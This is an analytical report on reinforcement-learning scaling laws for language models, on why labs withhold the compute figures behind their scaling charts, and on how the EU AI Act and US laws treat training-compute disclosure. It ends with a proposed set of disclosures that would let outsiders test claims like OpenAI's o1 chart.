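The fitted ceilings from these runs are not very reliable, and the paper warns against reading them as long-run limits. On MATH500, a set of competition problems, the maths run's ceiling was 100%, the highest value the fit allowed. On LiveCodeBench, a coding test, the mixed run's ceiling was 48.5% when compute was measured in GPU-hours and 38.0% when it was measured in training steps. Both fits used the same scores, but answers got longer during training, so later steps took more GPU-hours, which raised the ceiling in the GPU-hour fit.

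Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, disagree with ScaleRL more directly. They trained 63 models from the Qwen2.5 family, with 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters, on about 50,000 maths problems. They then fitted a power law to the error rate:

log(error) = −k × log(C) + E

Under this law, each tenfold increase in compute cuts the error by the same proportion, and with enough compute the error can get arbitrarily close to zero. Larger models had a larger k, though the improvement shrank above 32 billion parameters. The law fitted very closely, predicted the 72-billion-parameter model's results from those of smaller models, and also worked for Meta's Llama 3.

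The ScaleRL fit, in contrast, predicts that the error won't fall below 35.5% however long training lasts. Khatri and colleagues have the better evidence on this point because their run went on long enough for the curve to flatten. The best Qwen model in the other study reached only about 59% on its test problems, so that study doesn't show what happens as the error approaches zero. A power law can fit the improvement up to that point and still be wrong about where performance levels off.

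But Khatri and colleagues limited the ScaleRL procedure's search to ceilings between 45% and 80%. This did no harm on the long training run, where the best-fitting ceiling was well inside that range. On a short curve like o1's, the same procedure could not have returned the 100% ceiling in the example above.

A sigmoid fit can also seem more reliable than it is. *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (2026) applied the same formula to a system that learns to prove theorems, and the fitted ceiling varied by only 1.1% across fits that left out parts of the data. The paper still treats the fit as a supplement to long runs, because nobody can observe the true ceiling.

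### The same compute, spent differently

A single compute axis also leaves out how a developer divides the RL budget. Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *IsoCompute Playbook*, used about 120,000 GPU-hours to study this on three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. They measured compute in rollouts:

C = problems per step × answers per problem × steps

The best number of answers per problem rose with the budget, then leveled off. In one set of runs, 512 answers per problem remained the best choice even when the researchers tried 2,048. The extra answers made the model more reliable on easy problems it could already solve, and gave it more chances to find a rare correct solution on hard ones.

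Khatri and colleagues had found that the number of answers per problem hardly mattered, but they tried only 8 to 32 answers and kept the total batch size fixed. They expected that differences might appear in larger batches. The two results are compatible, but they mean that a rule found at one scale may fail at a larger one.

The best way to split compute within an RL run also depends on how the answers are scored. Wilhelm and Kao (2026), in *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?*, compared automatic rules with a second model that grades the reasoning. In their runs on a model with 3 billion parameters, the best split under most of the rules put about 72% of the FLOP into updating the model. With the grading model, it was about 44%, partly because the grader used some of the budget. The experiments were small, and the best split changed again when they judged the models on a different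 measure, but they argue convincingly that a total FLOP figure does not fully describe an RL run. If OpenAI put numbers on its axis, outsiders would still need to know how the compute was split to reproduce the curve.

### How much of the budget should go to RL?

ScaleRL holds the base model fixed. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (Shen, Li and colleagues, July 2026) varies the base model as well, which is practical only with very small models and a narrow task, in this case chess. The researchers pretrained models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters on records of human games, fine-tuned them on examples of lookahead, and then trained them with RL on chess puzzles. A model earned a reward only if every move in its solution was correct.

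From 36 combinations of pretraining and RL, they derived a joint law:

R = f(L) + g(N, T) × (log C_RL − log C_ref)

Here L is the pretraining loss, N the number of parameters and T the number of pretraining tokens. C_RL is RL compute and C_ref a fixed reference amount. The first term is the score at the reference amount, and g is the slope, the gain in score from each tenfold increase in RL compute. They used a straight line in log compute because most of their runs were too short to show a sigmoid's ceiling.

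Models with lower pretraining loss scored higher after RL, and models that had seen more pretraining tokens improved faster during RL. The same pattern appeared when the researchers trained a 1-billion-parameter language model on mathematical text. If it also holds for frontier models, the slope of the o1 chart describes OpenAI's RL on one base model, and Ord's exchange rate would change with the next base model.

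The best share of compute for RL rose with the total budget. For the 20-million-parameter model, it went from 5% to 32% along the line of best results. Shen and colleagues used the fitted law to compare model sizes and estimated the best share at about 20% for the 50-million-parameter model and 28% for the 680-million-parameter one, each at the budget where that size first became the best choice. RL is wasted on a weakly pretrained model, but once the base is good enough, more RL helps more than further pretraining.

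This applies to solving a puzzle in a single attempt. When the researchers allowed 16 attempts and counted a puzzle as solved if any of them succeeded, RL added little for the larger models, and more pretraining was often the better use of compute.

In their November paper, *An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines*, Patel, Confavreux and colleagues (2026) find instead that the RL share can fall over part of the range as the total budget grows. Their equations describe a very simple learner that makes a series of yes-or-no decisions. Supervised fine-tuning corrects each decision separately, while RL gives a reward only if the whole series is right. With six decisions, a learner that gets each one right 60% of the time earns a reward in about 5% of attempts. At 90% accuracy, it earns one in 53%. RL therefore starts slowly and then speeds up, and some fine-tuning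 beforehand shortens the slow part.

The two groups addressed slightly different questions. Shen and colleagues gave all their models the same fine-tuning and divided the rest of the compute between pretraining and RL. Patel and colleagues also varied the fine-tuning budget, so a smaller share for RL does not necessarily mean a larger share for pretraining. The chess result is the more useful guide because it comes from actual language-model training, but the toy model gives good reason not to assume that the upward trend in the chess result continues indefinitely.

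Song, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm*, question whether the training stages should be separate. In October they compared ordinary staged training with a method that mixes worked solutions into the later part of pretraining and continues to use them during RL. Their main comparison used a model with 124 million parameters, 20 billion tokens of pretraining text and logic puzzles for RL. When all compute was counted, staged training was most accurate at intermediate budgets and mixed training at larger ones. If this pattern holds, the best share of compute for RL depends on the training schedule as well as the budget. They describe their experiments as small-scale and do not offer a law for predicting larger runs.

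### How far the results carry to frontier models

ScaleRL's longest run is large by the standards of early 2025, taking about as many GPU-hours as R1-Zero's RL, on newer chips but with a much smaller model. Grok 4's RL would have taken more than 1,000 times as many chip-hours if half of Epoch AI's estimate for the whole run went to RL. Khatri and colleagues tested their forecast over a doubling of compute, so extending it by three orders of magnitude would be a guess. The gap is even larger for the chess law, whose largest hypothetical budget, 10²¹ FLOP, is about 50,000 times smaller than Epoch's estimate for GPT-5.

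The sigmoid shape is more likely to apply to other models than any of the fitted numbers. It held for both ScaleRL models, although the ceiling differed by ten points between the standard 8-billion-parameter run and Llama 4 Scout. A frontier laboratory could fit its own sigmoid early in a run and check it against later results, but an outsider cannot use ScaleRL's values of A and B for o3.

Repeated problems are another reason for caution about the ceiling. ScaleRL's longest run lasted 7,400 steps. If its batch of 2,048 means 128 problems with 16 answers each, the run went through its roughly 52,000 training problems about 18 times. The recipe also drops problems once the model solves them at least 90% of the time, so the difficult ones were repeated more often than that. Tan and colleagues found no significant harm from repeating problems up to 25 times, but clear overfitting at 100 times.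 The flattening near 65% may therefore be partly due to a shortage of fresh problems. A company that keeps writing new ones could reach a higher ceiling with the same method.

Khatri and colleagues drew their validation problems from the same collection as the training problems, which is sensible for testing a forecast but makes the curves look more orderly than the results a user would care about. Scores on AIME, which is separate from that collection, also rose consistently in the main run. But in runs with small batches, scores on outside benchmarks stalled while the validation score kept rising. The researchers acknowledge that they did not fully study how well the gains generalise.

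Results from maths training are also a poor guide to performance on other tasks. Tan and colleagues found very little improvement on coding and science questions, and their larger models got worse at logic puzzles. Even the direction of the effect can depend on the base model. In the Berkeley study, maths training raised Qwen's score on a planning benchmark from 54% to 66% but lowered its score on a tool-use test from 31% to 23%. Google's Gemma 3, trained on the same maths problems, lost four points on planning and gained nine on tool use.

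Frontier companies now use RL to train models for long tasks that involve many steps and tools. None of these experiments measured a scaling curve for that kind of training, which Khatri and colleagues list as future work. Instability could also be a larger problem there. In Khatri and colleagues' tests, a DeepSeek-style recipe became unstable after about 6,000 GPU-hours, as more and more answers hit the length limit. A sigmoid fitted to the earlier part of such a run would show only a smooth approach to its ceiling.

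## Why are the details withheld, and who can require them?

OpenAI's o1 announcement doesn't explain why its compute axes have no numbers. But the company has explained two related omissions, citing competition for both.

### What OpenAI has said

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives "the competitive landscape" and the safety implications of large models as the reasons for withholding training compute and other details. OpenAI said it planned to share more technical details with additional third parties who could advise it on how to weigh those concerns against the scientific value of openness.

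The report does not explain what danger disclosing a compute figure would create. In another passage, OpenAI argues that predicting the capabilities of future models is important for safety, and hopes that registering predictions before large training runs will become a common goal in the field. Outsiders could check such predictions more easily if they knew how much compute each run used.

The other explanation is for hiding o1's chain of thought. OpenAI said it had weighed several factors, including user experience, "competitive advantage" and the option of monitoring the model's reasoning. We can infer little about the charts from this, because a rival can train its own model on another model's chains of thought, as DeepSeek did when it trained six smaller models on R1's data, but not on a FLOP figure.

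Any other reason is an inference. In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) suggest that companies investing heavily in compute may see it as a core competitive advantage and deliberately keep quiet about it. They do not attribute this motive to any particular company.

### What a rival could learn from a labelled axis

Rivals could use a labelled curve to estimate how much to spend and how much improvement each further increase would bring. In September 2024, an outsider could reasonably have guessed that o1's RL took either 10²² or 10²⁴ FLOP. At R1-Zero's cost per FLOP, that is roughly $200,000 or $20 million. A start-up could try the cheaper run almost immediately, but would probably need new investors for the more expensive one.

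Larger companies would benefit too. They must order chips long before they use them, and a rival's labelled curve would help them decide how many to set aside for RL. It would also save them some of the costly experiments needed to find where the gains begin.

This is a good commercial argument, but OpenAI had already disclosed the most valuable information. Its charts showed that RL worked and that accuracy kept rising over a hundredfold increase in compute. Four months later, DeepSeek released a model about as good as o1 without having seen the compute figures.

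The safety argument for withholding a compute figure is weaker than the one for withholding a training method. A figure could do harm if it showed that a dangerous capability took surprisingly little compute, or if it led more companies to join a race. But DeepSeek's low figure for R1 has been public since September 2025, so withholding o1's figure no longer hides how little compute that level of reasoning can take.

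### Why some companies publish

DeepSeek, Nvidia and Microsoft all published enough about their RL runs for outsiders to estimate the compute. Their market positions probably explain part of their openness. Nvidia sells chips, so it gains when other companies copy an RL recipe that works. Microsoft sells cloud computing, and its Phi-4-reasoning is a small model, so details about it reveal little about the cost of a frontier model. DeepSeek releases its model weights, so it has less to protect, and its low costs were good publicity.

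Market position does not explain everything, though. Nvidia and Microsoft declined to take part in Wan and colleagues' index. Meta and Alibaba give away weights, as DeepSeek does, but disclose much less about compute. The three highest-scoring companies in the index sell mainly to other businesses, even though one company told the researchers that this kind of transparency was not appropriate for such businesses.

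A company can also disclose more about some of its models than others. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, scored 39 models on 21 documentation criteria based on the EU AI Act. OpenAI's two open-weight GPT-OSS models tied for third place. The criteria cover much more than compute, but the result suggests that OpenAI is more open about its open-weight models than about those it sells access to.

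### The transparency scores

The latest edition of the index, from December 2025, has nine indicators for compute, such as the amount used in the final run, the amount including experiments, the hardware, the length of the run and the energy used. Wan and colleagues scored one flagship model from each of 13 companies.

| Company and model | Score on compute |
|---|---|
| IBM (Granite 3.3), Writer (Palmyra X5) | 100% |
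| DeepSeek (R1) | 44% |
| AI21 Labs (Jamba 1.6), Meta (Llama 4) | 22% |
| Alibaba (Qwen 3), Amazon (Nova Premier), Google (Gemini 2.5), xAI (Grok 3) | 11% |
| Anthropic (Claude 4), Midjourney (V7), Mistral (Medium 3), OpenAI (o3) | 0% |

Alibaba, Amazon, Google and xAI each scored 11%, which is one indicator out of nine. They must have earned it by naming their compute provider, because nine companies did that and only nine scored above zero. This is also the easiest indicator to earn, especially for a company that owns its data centres. OpenAI prepared its own report for the index, so the researchers are unlikely to have given it a zero because they overlooked something.

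Wan and colleagues found that the models with the highest estimated compute came from the most secretive developers. IBM's and Writer's models are much cheaper. IBM put the cost of its 8-billion-parameter Granite model at $10 million, including $2 million for the final pretraining run and $2 million for post-training and its experiments. OpenAI has not given as useful a comparison of the two stages for any of its reasoning models, though post-training includes more than RL.

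The average score across all 100 indicators fell from 58 in 2024 to 41 in 2025. Companies didn't necessarily become that much more secretive, because 55 of the indicators were new and the researchers had made several others stricter. AI21 Labs is a clearer case, because it disclosed a training total of 6 × 10²³ FLOP in 2024 and no figure in 2025. The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report also fell, from 74% to 30%, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the project's summary page.

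None of the nine definitions mentions RL, so a company could get full marks by publishing one total for the whole training run. That total would not be enough to label the axis of an RL chart.

### What the EU AI Act requires

European regulators can obtain compute figures that companies keep from everyone else. The AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation. Annex XI, as adopted in 2024, lists the computational resources used for training, such as the number of FLOP, among that documentation's contents.

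According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), national authorities and the AI Office, which supervises these models for the Commission, can request the documentation. Companies that build products on a model also receive documentation, but the Act does not require it to include training compute. The public gets a summary of the training data.

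The law also presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses a systemic risk, and its provider must notify the Commission within two weeks. The notification must include the compute estimate and the method used to calculate it, according to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*.

The guidelines' annex on training compute does not mention RL, but under its general rule, providers should count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities, which clearly includes updating the model. Generating the rollouts should count too, because the annex counts the compute used to generate private synthetic data, including data the developer discards. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, it must count the compute for all 100. By the same logic, a group of 16 rollouts that all receive the same score would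 count, although the model learns nothing from their scores.

For models below the systemic-risk level, the annex counts only compute "directly contributing to parameter updates". It is less clear whether that includes rollout generation. If it doesn't, the RL total drops by about a quarter, because generation takes 2 of the 8 FLOP per parameter per token.

Providers can leave out several other kinds of compute:

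- experiments that help only through the lessons staff learn from them
- evaluations and safety tests that do not improve the model
- training a separate reward model to score answers
- training a larger model whose outputs the new model learns from

The last exclusion could hide a lot of RL. Under this rule, R1's own training would not count towards the total for Nvidia's Llama-Nemotron Ultra, which learned from R1's reasoning. A company could also put most of its RL into a large internal model and sell a smaller one trained on that model's answers.

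The guidelines call for an estimate that the provider believes is accurate to within 30%, or about a tenth of a decade on a logarithmic axis. Outside estimates, such as those for R1-Zero and GPT-5, are far less precise. But the annex covers only total compute, not the compute used in each stage. If GPT-5's RL took 10% as much compute as its pretraining, the entire RL stage would be smaller than the permitted error.

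Providers also have more time to comply for the models in the best-known charts. The deadline is 2 August 2027 for models put on the market before 2 August 2025, which include o1, o3 and Grok 4. GPT-5 doesn't qualify because OpenAI released it five days after the cut-off. The Commission gained the power to impose fines in August 2026, and PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* gives the maximum as 3% of global annual turnover or €15 million.

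The EU AI Act exempts open-source models from its documentation duties under certain conditions, unless they pose a systemic risk. DeepSeek-V3's pretraining and R1's RL together took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a third of the systemic-risk threshold. If R1 meets the other conditions, the Act would not have required DeepSeek even to document the figures it published.

### Thomson 1, stage by stage

Thomson Reuters has published a compute disclosure that uses the Commission's method. In August 2026, Chen, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Thomson*, reported the compute for each stage of Thomson 1, a reasoning model for legal, tax and news work. They built it by further training Alibaba's open-weight Qwen3.5-397B, and calculated the FLOP from chip time and utilisation.

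| Stage of the large model | GPU-hours | Utilisation | FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continued pretraining | 36,300 | 85% | 2.50 × 10²³ |
| Training on preferred and rejected answers | 1,000 | 66% | 0.05 × 10²³ |
| RL stage 1, model | 13,300 | 35% | 0.38 × 10²³ |
| RL stage 1, judges | 2,000 | 35% | 0.06 × 10²³ |
| RL stage 2, model | 30,800 | 56% | 1.40 × 10²³ |
| RL stage 2, judges | 4,400 | 56% | 0.20 × 10²³ |
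| Total | 87,800 | | 4.60 × 10²³ |

The GPU-hours for each row are calculated from the published chip counts and times. The judges are language models that graded the answers during RL and account for about an eighth of the RL compute. The guidelines exclude the compute for training reward models but do not mention the compute for running them, so Chen and colleagues counted it for completeness.

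RL made up 44% of the FLOP and 58% of the GPU-hours, so it used less arithmetic than continued pretraining but more chip time. Outsiders can calculate both measures here, but they could not tell which one xAI's slide for Grok 4 showed.

The utilisation figures are the weak part of the disclosure. Chen and colleagues measured them on a smaller model and applied them to the large one. For RL, utilisation varied a lot, at 35% ± 16.5 in the first stage and 56% ± 19 in the second. If both were at the low end of their ranges, RL took about 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP, and if both were at the high end, it took about 2.8 × 10²³. Although the RL figure varies by a factor of two, the total would change by only about 17% either way, which is within the Commission's margin.

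The utilisation figures also look too high. DeepSeek reached about 39% in pretraining and Epoch assumes 5% to 20% for RL, while Chen and colleagues report 85% and up to 56%. They may have measured how much of the time the chips were busy rather than how much of their peak arithmetic they performed. The Commission's formula uses the "average percentage of GPU utilisation", which could mean either. At 5% to 20%, Thomson's RL would have taken 0.2 to 0.8 × 10²³ FLOP, 2.5 to 10 times less than reported. Chen and colleagues name the 6-FLOP rule as an independent check but give no result for it. They say assuming 30% throughout would cut the total by more than half.

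The total also leaves out the compute used to train the Qwen model, which the guidelines say should be counted when a model is built from existing weights. Chen and colleagues compare their 4.6 × 10²³ FLOP with the 10²⁵ threshold and conclude that Thomson falls well below it, but the comparison is incomplete without Alibaba's figure.

The law may not have required Thomson Reuters to document its training. Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* explains that a company that modifies a model normally counts as its provider only if the modification takes more than a third of the original training compute. Thomson Reuters modified Qwen3.5-397B, which uses 17 billion parameters per token. If Alibaba trained that model on more than about 14 trillion tokens, Thomson Reuters' additional training used less than a third of the original compute.

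Thomson Reuters also had a reason to publish a low number. It argues in its report that many institutions can afford to build a competitive model from open weights, and puts the chip cost of the final run at under $450,000. Development as a whole cost about $40 million, mostly for reusable research, infrastructure and experiments. Disclosing only the compute for the final run would therefore show rivals about 1% of the spending.

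### What the United States requires

US law has mostly used compute to decide which models it covers. President Biden's 2023 Executive Order 14110 set a threshold of 10²⁶ operations for reporting to the federal government. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) points out that the order did not specify whether fine-tuning counted. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

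California's SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, explicitly including those used for fine-tuning and RL. The law took effect on 1 January 2026, according to *Silent Revision* (2026), a study of changes to companies' safety frameworks. It does not require developers to publish the total. Large developers must publish a safety framework and summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, and developers must report serious safety incidents to the state. If Anthropic counted compute as the law does, most of its 2026 models fall below the threshold.

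New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 both take effect at the start of 2027. They mainly require safety frameworks and incident reports, and Illinois adds annual independent audits from 2028. None of these requirements would make a developer publish a FLOP figure or report RL compute separately from pretraining compute.

Companies have disclosed some figures to meet conditions for journal publication or a stock-market listing, which are set outside AI law. DeepSeek submitted its R1 costs during peer review at Nature, and MiniMax and Z.ai disclosed their research compute spending when they went public. OpenAI or Anthropic would probably disclose spending totals too if they went public, but investors have little reason to ask how many FLOP went into each point on a scaling plot.

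## What does the secrecy do to a science of scaling?

Secrecy about compute makes the laboratories' scaling claims hard to prove wrong. OpenAI wrote in the caption to its 2024 charts that o1's performance "smoothly improves" with compute, which describes almost any upward trend. A scaling law is a stronger claim because it makes predictions about future runs that can turn out to be wrong.

### What a test needs

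An outsider has to know what the compute axis measures to test a scaling law. In their chess experiments, Shen and colleagues measured compute in FLOP instead of training time or steps, to isolate the compute that the algorithm itself uses. How model size is counted also matters. In *(Mis)Fitting*, Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer (2025) refitted scaling laws to several sets of pretraining runs, changing one choice at a time. In one set, leaving out the embedding parameters, which turn tokens into the numbers a model works with, changed the law substantially, and the difference grew with scale.

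The number and size of the runs matter because people mostly use scaling laws to extrapolate beyond them. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) took four published sets of pretraining runs and looked for curves that fitted each set at least as well as the curve from the standard procedure. They extended these curves to 300 times the compute of the largest run. On the most pessimistic curve, reaching the same loss took 14 to 146 times as much compute as on the most optimistic one, depending on the dataset. Better curve-fitting software would narrow part of that range, but an outsider can't even tell how wide it is unless the points are public, as they were here.

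Failed runs can change a slope too. Suppose o1's smallest runs all worked but OpenAI needed ten equal-sized attempts to get the largest one right. Counting every attempt would stretch the training panel from two decades of compute to three, and its slope would fall from 16.5 points per decade to 11. Epoch AI wrote in May 2025 that it had no information on research costs, even from relatively transparent developers.

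The test also has to stay the same from one point to the next, and the choice of score can determine whether progress looks smooth. In *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026) trained agents on two video games. When they gave the agents a chess-style rating based on simulated contests, results extrapolated well, by up to two orders of magnitude of compute. The same agents' average game scores did not extrapolate well. In one game, the best model size also shrank for a while as compute grew, but the overall upward trend hid this.

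*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined published attempts to predict language models' task scores from pretraining loss. A straight-line law fit closely only 39% of the time, and small changes in the set-up could reverse or remove the trend.

Zheng and colleagues argue that a scaling study should centre on checking predictions. Public research often falls short of this standard too. Li and colleagues surveyed 51 scaling papers and found that most did not report meaningfully validating their laws.

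### What "smoothly improves" could mean

The o1 plot supports the weakest reading, that the dots OpenAI chose to show rise steadily. It also supports, a little less firmly, the claim that each tenfold increase in compute added about the same number of points to the score within the range shown.

However, it is not much of a finding that the line is straight. The Berkeley paper *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* analyses a simplified model of RL in which training shifts a language model towards strategies that work. A straight line and a sigmoid both stayed within 1% of the true path while the chance of choosing a valid strategy rose by up to 30 percentage points. On o1's training panel, accuracy rises by 33 points. If real training behaves at all like the simplified model, the dots would fall close to a straight line whether or not a ceiling was near.

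Stronger readings of the caption are untestable with what OpenAI published:

- *More RL compute caused the improvement.* This requires the length of o1's answers at each dot, and confirmation that the base model and training method did not change.
- *Improvement will continue.* This requires a forecast with a stated range, which OpenAI did not give.
- *Reasoning in general improves smoothly.* This requires training curves for benchmarks other than AIME.
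- *Another developer would get similar gains for the same compute.* This requires the compute.

OpenAI also wrote in the o1 post that the constraints on scaling RL "differ substantially from those of LLM pretraining". That may well be true, but the post doesn't name any of these constraints.

With so little disclosed, careful readers reached very different conclusions. In May 2025, Epoch AI thought the o1 and o3 curves looked much like the classic pretraining laws, and took this as a sign that reasoning training scales in a similar way. Five months later, Ord used the same charts to argue that reasoning training scales far worse than pretraining. The resemblance is real, since both kinds of training can produce a straight line on a logarithmic axis, but readers can infer little from it about how much compute each gain requires.

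### How outsiders found an error in the Chinchilla paper

In pretraining research, outsiders have recovered data from a properly labelled figure. Hoffmann and colleagues plotted the losses behind their scaling law but did not release a table of them. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Tamay Besiroglu and three colleagues at Epoch AI converted the figure from the PDF to a format that stores the position and colour of every dot as text. They used the axis labels to turn positions into model sizes and FLOP, and the colour scale to read each loss to within about 0.01. They recovered 245 of the more than 400 runs in the study.

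They then repeated the original fit and got a different equation:

loss = 1.82 + 482 / N^0.348 + 2085 / D^0.366

The published version was 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28. Much of the mismatch came from rounding. Hoffmann and colleagues rounded the exponent for training text from 0.2849 to 0.28, which overstates the penalty for limited text by about 13% at 100 billion tokens. Besiroglu's team found the unrounded figures in comments in the paper's source files, but these still fitted worse than the new equation. One of the Hoffmann paper's lead authors then confirmed that this was because the fitting program had averaged the errors instead of adding them up, and so stopped too early.

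The same mistake explained some suspiciously precise results. Hoffmann and colleagues gave the exponent that relates the best model size to compute as between 0.454 and 0.455. Besiroglu's team calculated that getting an interval that narrow would take about 600,000 training runs.

The correction did not change the paper's main advice. The published equation had implied training on about 70 tokens per parameter, although DeepMind trained Chinchilla on 20. The corrected equation implies about 20, which agrees with the other two methods in the paper. But it reduces Chinchilla's predicted advantage over Gopher from about 0.06 in loss to about 0.03.

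Besiroglu's team also dropped five runs that fitted badly, but reported the results with and without them, so a reader who disagrees with the exclusion can see how much it matters. Including them raises the best ratio of tokens to parameters from about 20 to 25.6.

Sun and Xiao (2026) have since repeated the check in *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures*, using software they wrote to decode such figures without human help. They recovered 115 runs from another of the paper's plots and found an interval more than 40 times wider than the published one, in line with the earlier correction. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) examined a separate problem, the mismatch between the standard formula and the parameter counts listed in the paper's table of 50 model architectures. The key results held under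 all three ways of counting parameters.

### Why the same audit fails on o1

Perfect measurements of the o1 dots would not help much, because they would give only ratios of compute. Sun and Xiao's software reads tick labels to calibrate an axis, and reports a panel as uncalibrated if it can't read them.

The bigger obstacle is that OpenAI published no equation. Besiroglu's team could find a mistake because Hoffmann and colleagues had published five parameter values and a confidence interval, which were inconsistent with their plotted data. The o1 points could contradict "smoothly improves" only if they jumped around, and OpenAI would be unlikely to have published a chart like that.

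A scaling plot can support a testable prediction even if it omits absolute compute. OpenAI's GPT-4 report hid absolute compute but predicted the model's final loss, and that prediction could have turned out wrong. OpenAI could have made the same kind of prediction for o1 without putting FLOP on the axis.

### How unchecked figures become background facts

Other researchers now cite the laboratories' figures as established. Khatri and colleagues begin their ScaleRL paper with three figures on the growth of RL compute. One is R1-Zero's 100,000 GPU-hours, which a reader can check against DeepSeek's numbers. For the other two, an increase of more than tenfold from o1 to o3 and "a similar leap from Grok-3 to Grok-4", they cite announcements by OpenAI and xAI. Neither of those companies has published the compute for any of the four models.

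The claims also became more definite in the ScaleRL paper, which names both starting models although neither of the posts it cites does. The names are probably right, but a reader can't confirm them from those posts. None of ScaleRL's results depend on the two figures, so the harm is small unless later papers start citing ScaleRL for them.

Another case is more worrying because it concerns the shape of the curve. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) described "smooth, predictable gains" from RL and plotted them against compute "measured in steps", but the text of the post gives no step count, FLOP figure or model size. Six months later, *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* listed Muse Spark alongside the work of Tan, Shen and their colleagues, and wrote that these studies "establish empirical scaling relationships". Tan and Shen's teams published their model sizes, compute and fits, whereas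 Meta published a plot in an announcement.

Steps are also a poor measure of compute for Muse Spark in particular. Meta penalised long thinking during RL. On AIME and some other tests, the model first improved by thinking longer, then learned to solve problems with far fewer tokens, then began thinking longer again. If its training answers followed the same pattern, the compute per step also rose, fell and rose again, and a straight line plotted against steps would not be straight when plotted against FLOP.

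Outside estimates can spread in the same way, as Epoch AI's mistaken figure for DeepSeek-R1 did when it became a guide to o1.

### Has secrecy held research back?

Qin, Li and colleagues (2024) complained in *O1 Replication Journey* that the lack of detail about o1 "hampers technological progress". They had to guess how it worked. Between 12 September and 8 October 2024 they tried four ways of constructing long chains of thought, built a model to grade individual reasoning steps, and assembled trees of possible solutions. They then trained a model on 327 worked solutions that included the mistakes and the backtracking. It scored about eight percentage points higher on a set of maths problems than a model trained in the ordinary way. They believed that they had decoded the most crucial part of o1, but outsiders cannot check this from OpenAI's announcement.

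Other groups made similar guesses. In December, *Scaling of Search and Learning* (Zeng, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) laid out a roadmap for reproducing o1, starting from OpenAI's statement that RL was the main technique and including search as one of four main components. A month later, DeepSeek released R1, which had learned to reason without tree search or a model that graded each step. People outside OpenAI don't know whether o1 used both, but a sentence or two from the company could have saved several teams a lot of work.

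Outsiders also work at much smaller scales. Only 13 of the 51 papers in Li and colleagues' survey trained a model with more than 2 billion parameters. Khatri and colleagues wrote that dependence on large experiments "sidelines most of the academic community", and their own study used over 400,000 GPU-hours, which would cost about $1 million at $2 to $3 an hour. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) describes mixed results in predicting task performance from small experiments, but it also reports that pretraining loss tracks capability well as long as the training data stays the same. Outsiders can't use this to compare closed models, because they don't know what data those models were trained on.

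There is also a good case that the secrecy spurred open research. Muennighoff and colleagues wrote that o1's undisclosed methods had led to "many replication efforts", and they released their own, with an open model, data and code, within five months of o1. In May 2025, Epoch AI knew of no rigorous research on scaling laws for reasoning training. By October, 13 months after o1, Khatri and colleagues had published a method that forecast the second half of a long RL run, and released code for fitting the curves.

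Academic papers often omit information too. Of the 51 that Li and colleagues surveyed, 19 came with analysis code and 17 with scores or saved models. According to the survey, even the 2020 paper by Kaplan and colleagues, which started much of this research, omitted its curve-fitting method.

The recovery was fast, mostly because other companies published their methods. ScaleRL combines existing techniques, including a loss function and a precision fix that MiniMax had described. DeepSeek had published the algorithm behind R1 in February 2024, seven months before OpenAI announced o1. OpenAI gave others a reason to try, but they would have had far less to build on if every company had disclosed as little as OpenAI did.

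Khatri and colleagues compared ScaleRL with public recipes from DeepSeek, MiniMax, Mistral and the Qwen-based DAPO project. They could not include OpenAI's recipe because it is secret, so nobody outside the company knows whether the best public recipe scales better or worse than the one behind OpenAI's well-known scaling chart.

### What OpenAI could disclose without giving away the recipe

Most proposals for openness would require companies to disclose a great deal. *O1 Replication Journey -- Part 2* (2024) includes a transparency index that covers the base model, the search algorithm and the way researchers generated their long chains of thought. A company with a product to protect will refuse to disclose all of this. Checking a scaling claim requires much less information, and the six items below would be enough for a reasonable test of o1's claim.

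| Disclosure | What an outsider could conclude about o1 |
|---|---|
| RL compute in FLOP for one dot on the training panel | The compute for every other dot, and how far RL could grow before it matched pretraining |
| Average tokens per answer at each dot | How much of the 33-point gain came from longer answers |
| Exam papers, attempts per problem and tools | The error on each dot, and whether the two panels are comparable |
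| Whether the dots share a run, a base model and a method | Whether one curve should pass through all of them |
| Number and total compute of the runs left out | The real cost of moving along the curve |
| A fitted curve, published before the next large run | Whether the trend predicts anything |

Disclosing o1's RL compute in FLOP would resolve the most uncertainty. Outside estimates run from about 2 × 10²² to 1.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. If o1's base model took 10²⁵ FLOP to pretrain, RL compute could grow about 500-fold before matching pretraining under the low estimate, but only about 7-fold under the high one. The figure would also help rivals the most, so OpenAI could reasonably withhold it until its next model was out.

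Token counts could change the slope that Ord relied on, by separating the effect of longer answers from RL's other effects. OpenAI would reveal little by publishing them, because customers already see token counts on their bills.

The number of attempts is even less sensitive. If OpenAI averaged 64 attempts per problem over 30 problems, o1's two slopes would each have a standard error of about one point per tenfold increase in compute, and the gap between them would be well beyond sampling error.

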